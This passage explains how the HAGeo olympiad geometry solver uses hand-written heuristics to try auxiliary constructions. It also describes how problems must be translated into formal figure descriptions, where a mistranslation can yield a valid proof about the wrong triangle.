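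HAGeo, the system in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), uses hand-written heuristics instead. If its engine can't solve a problem, HAGeo tries different constructions and runs the engine again for each one. A developer can read the heuristics to see why the program tried a particular point. However, a finished proof that starts with "let D be the midpoint of BC" could have come from either kind of system.

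All these systems also need a person or a program to translate the problem into a formal description of the figure. *NL2AGBench* (2026) describes this as a key bottleneck, even though Newclid, an alternative to AlphaGeometry, has made the formal language easier to use. If the translation wrongly states that AB equals BC, the engine may produce a valid proof about a different triangle from the one in the problem.
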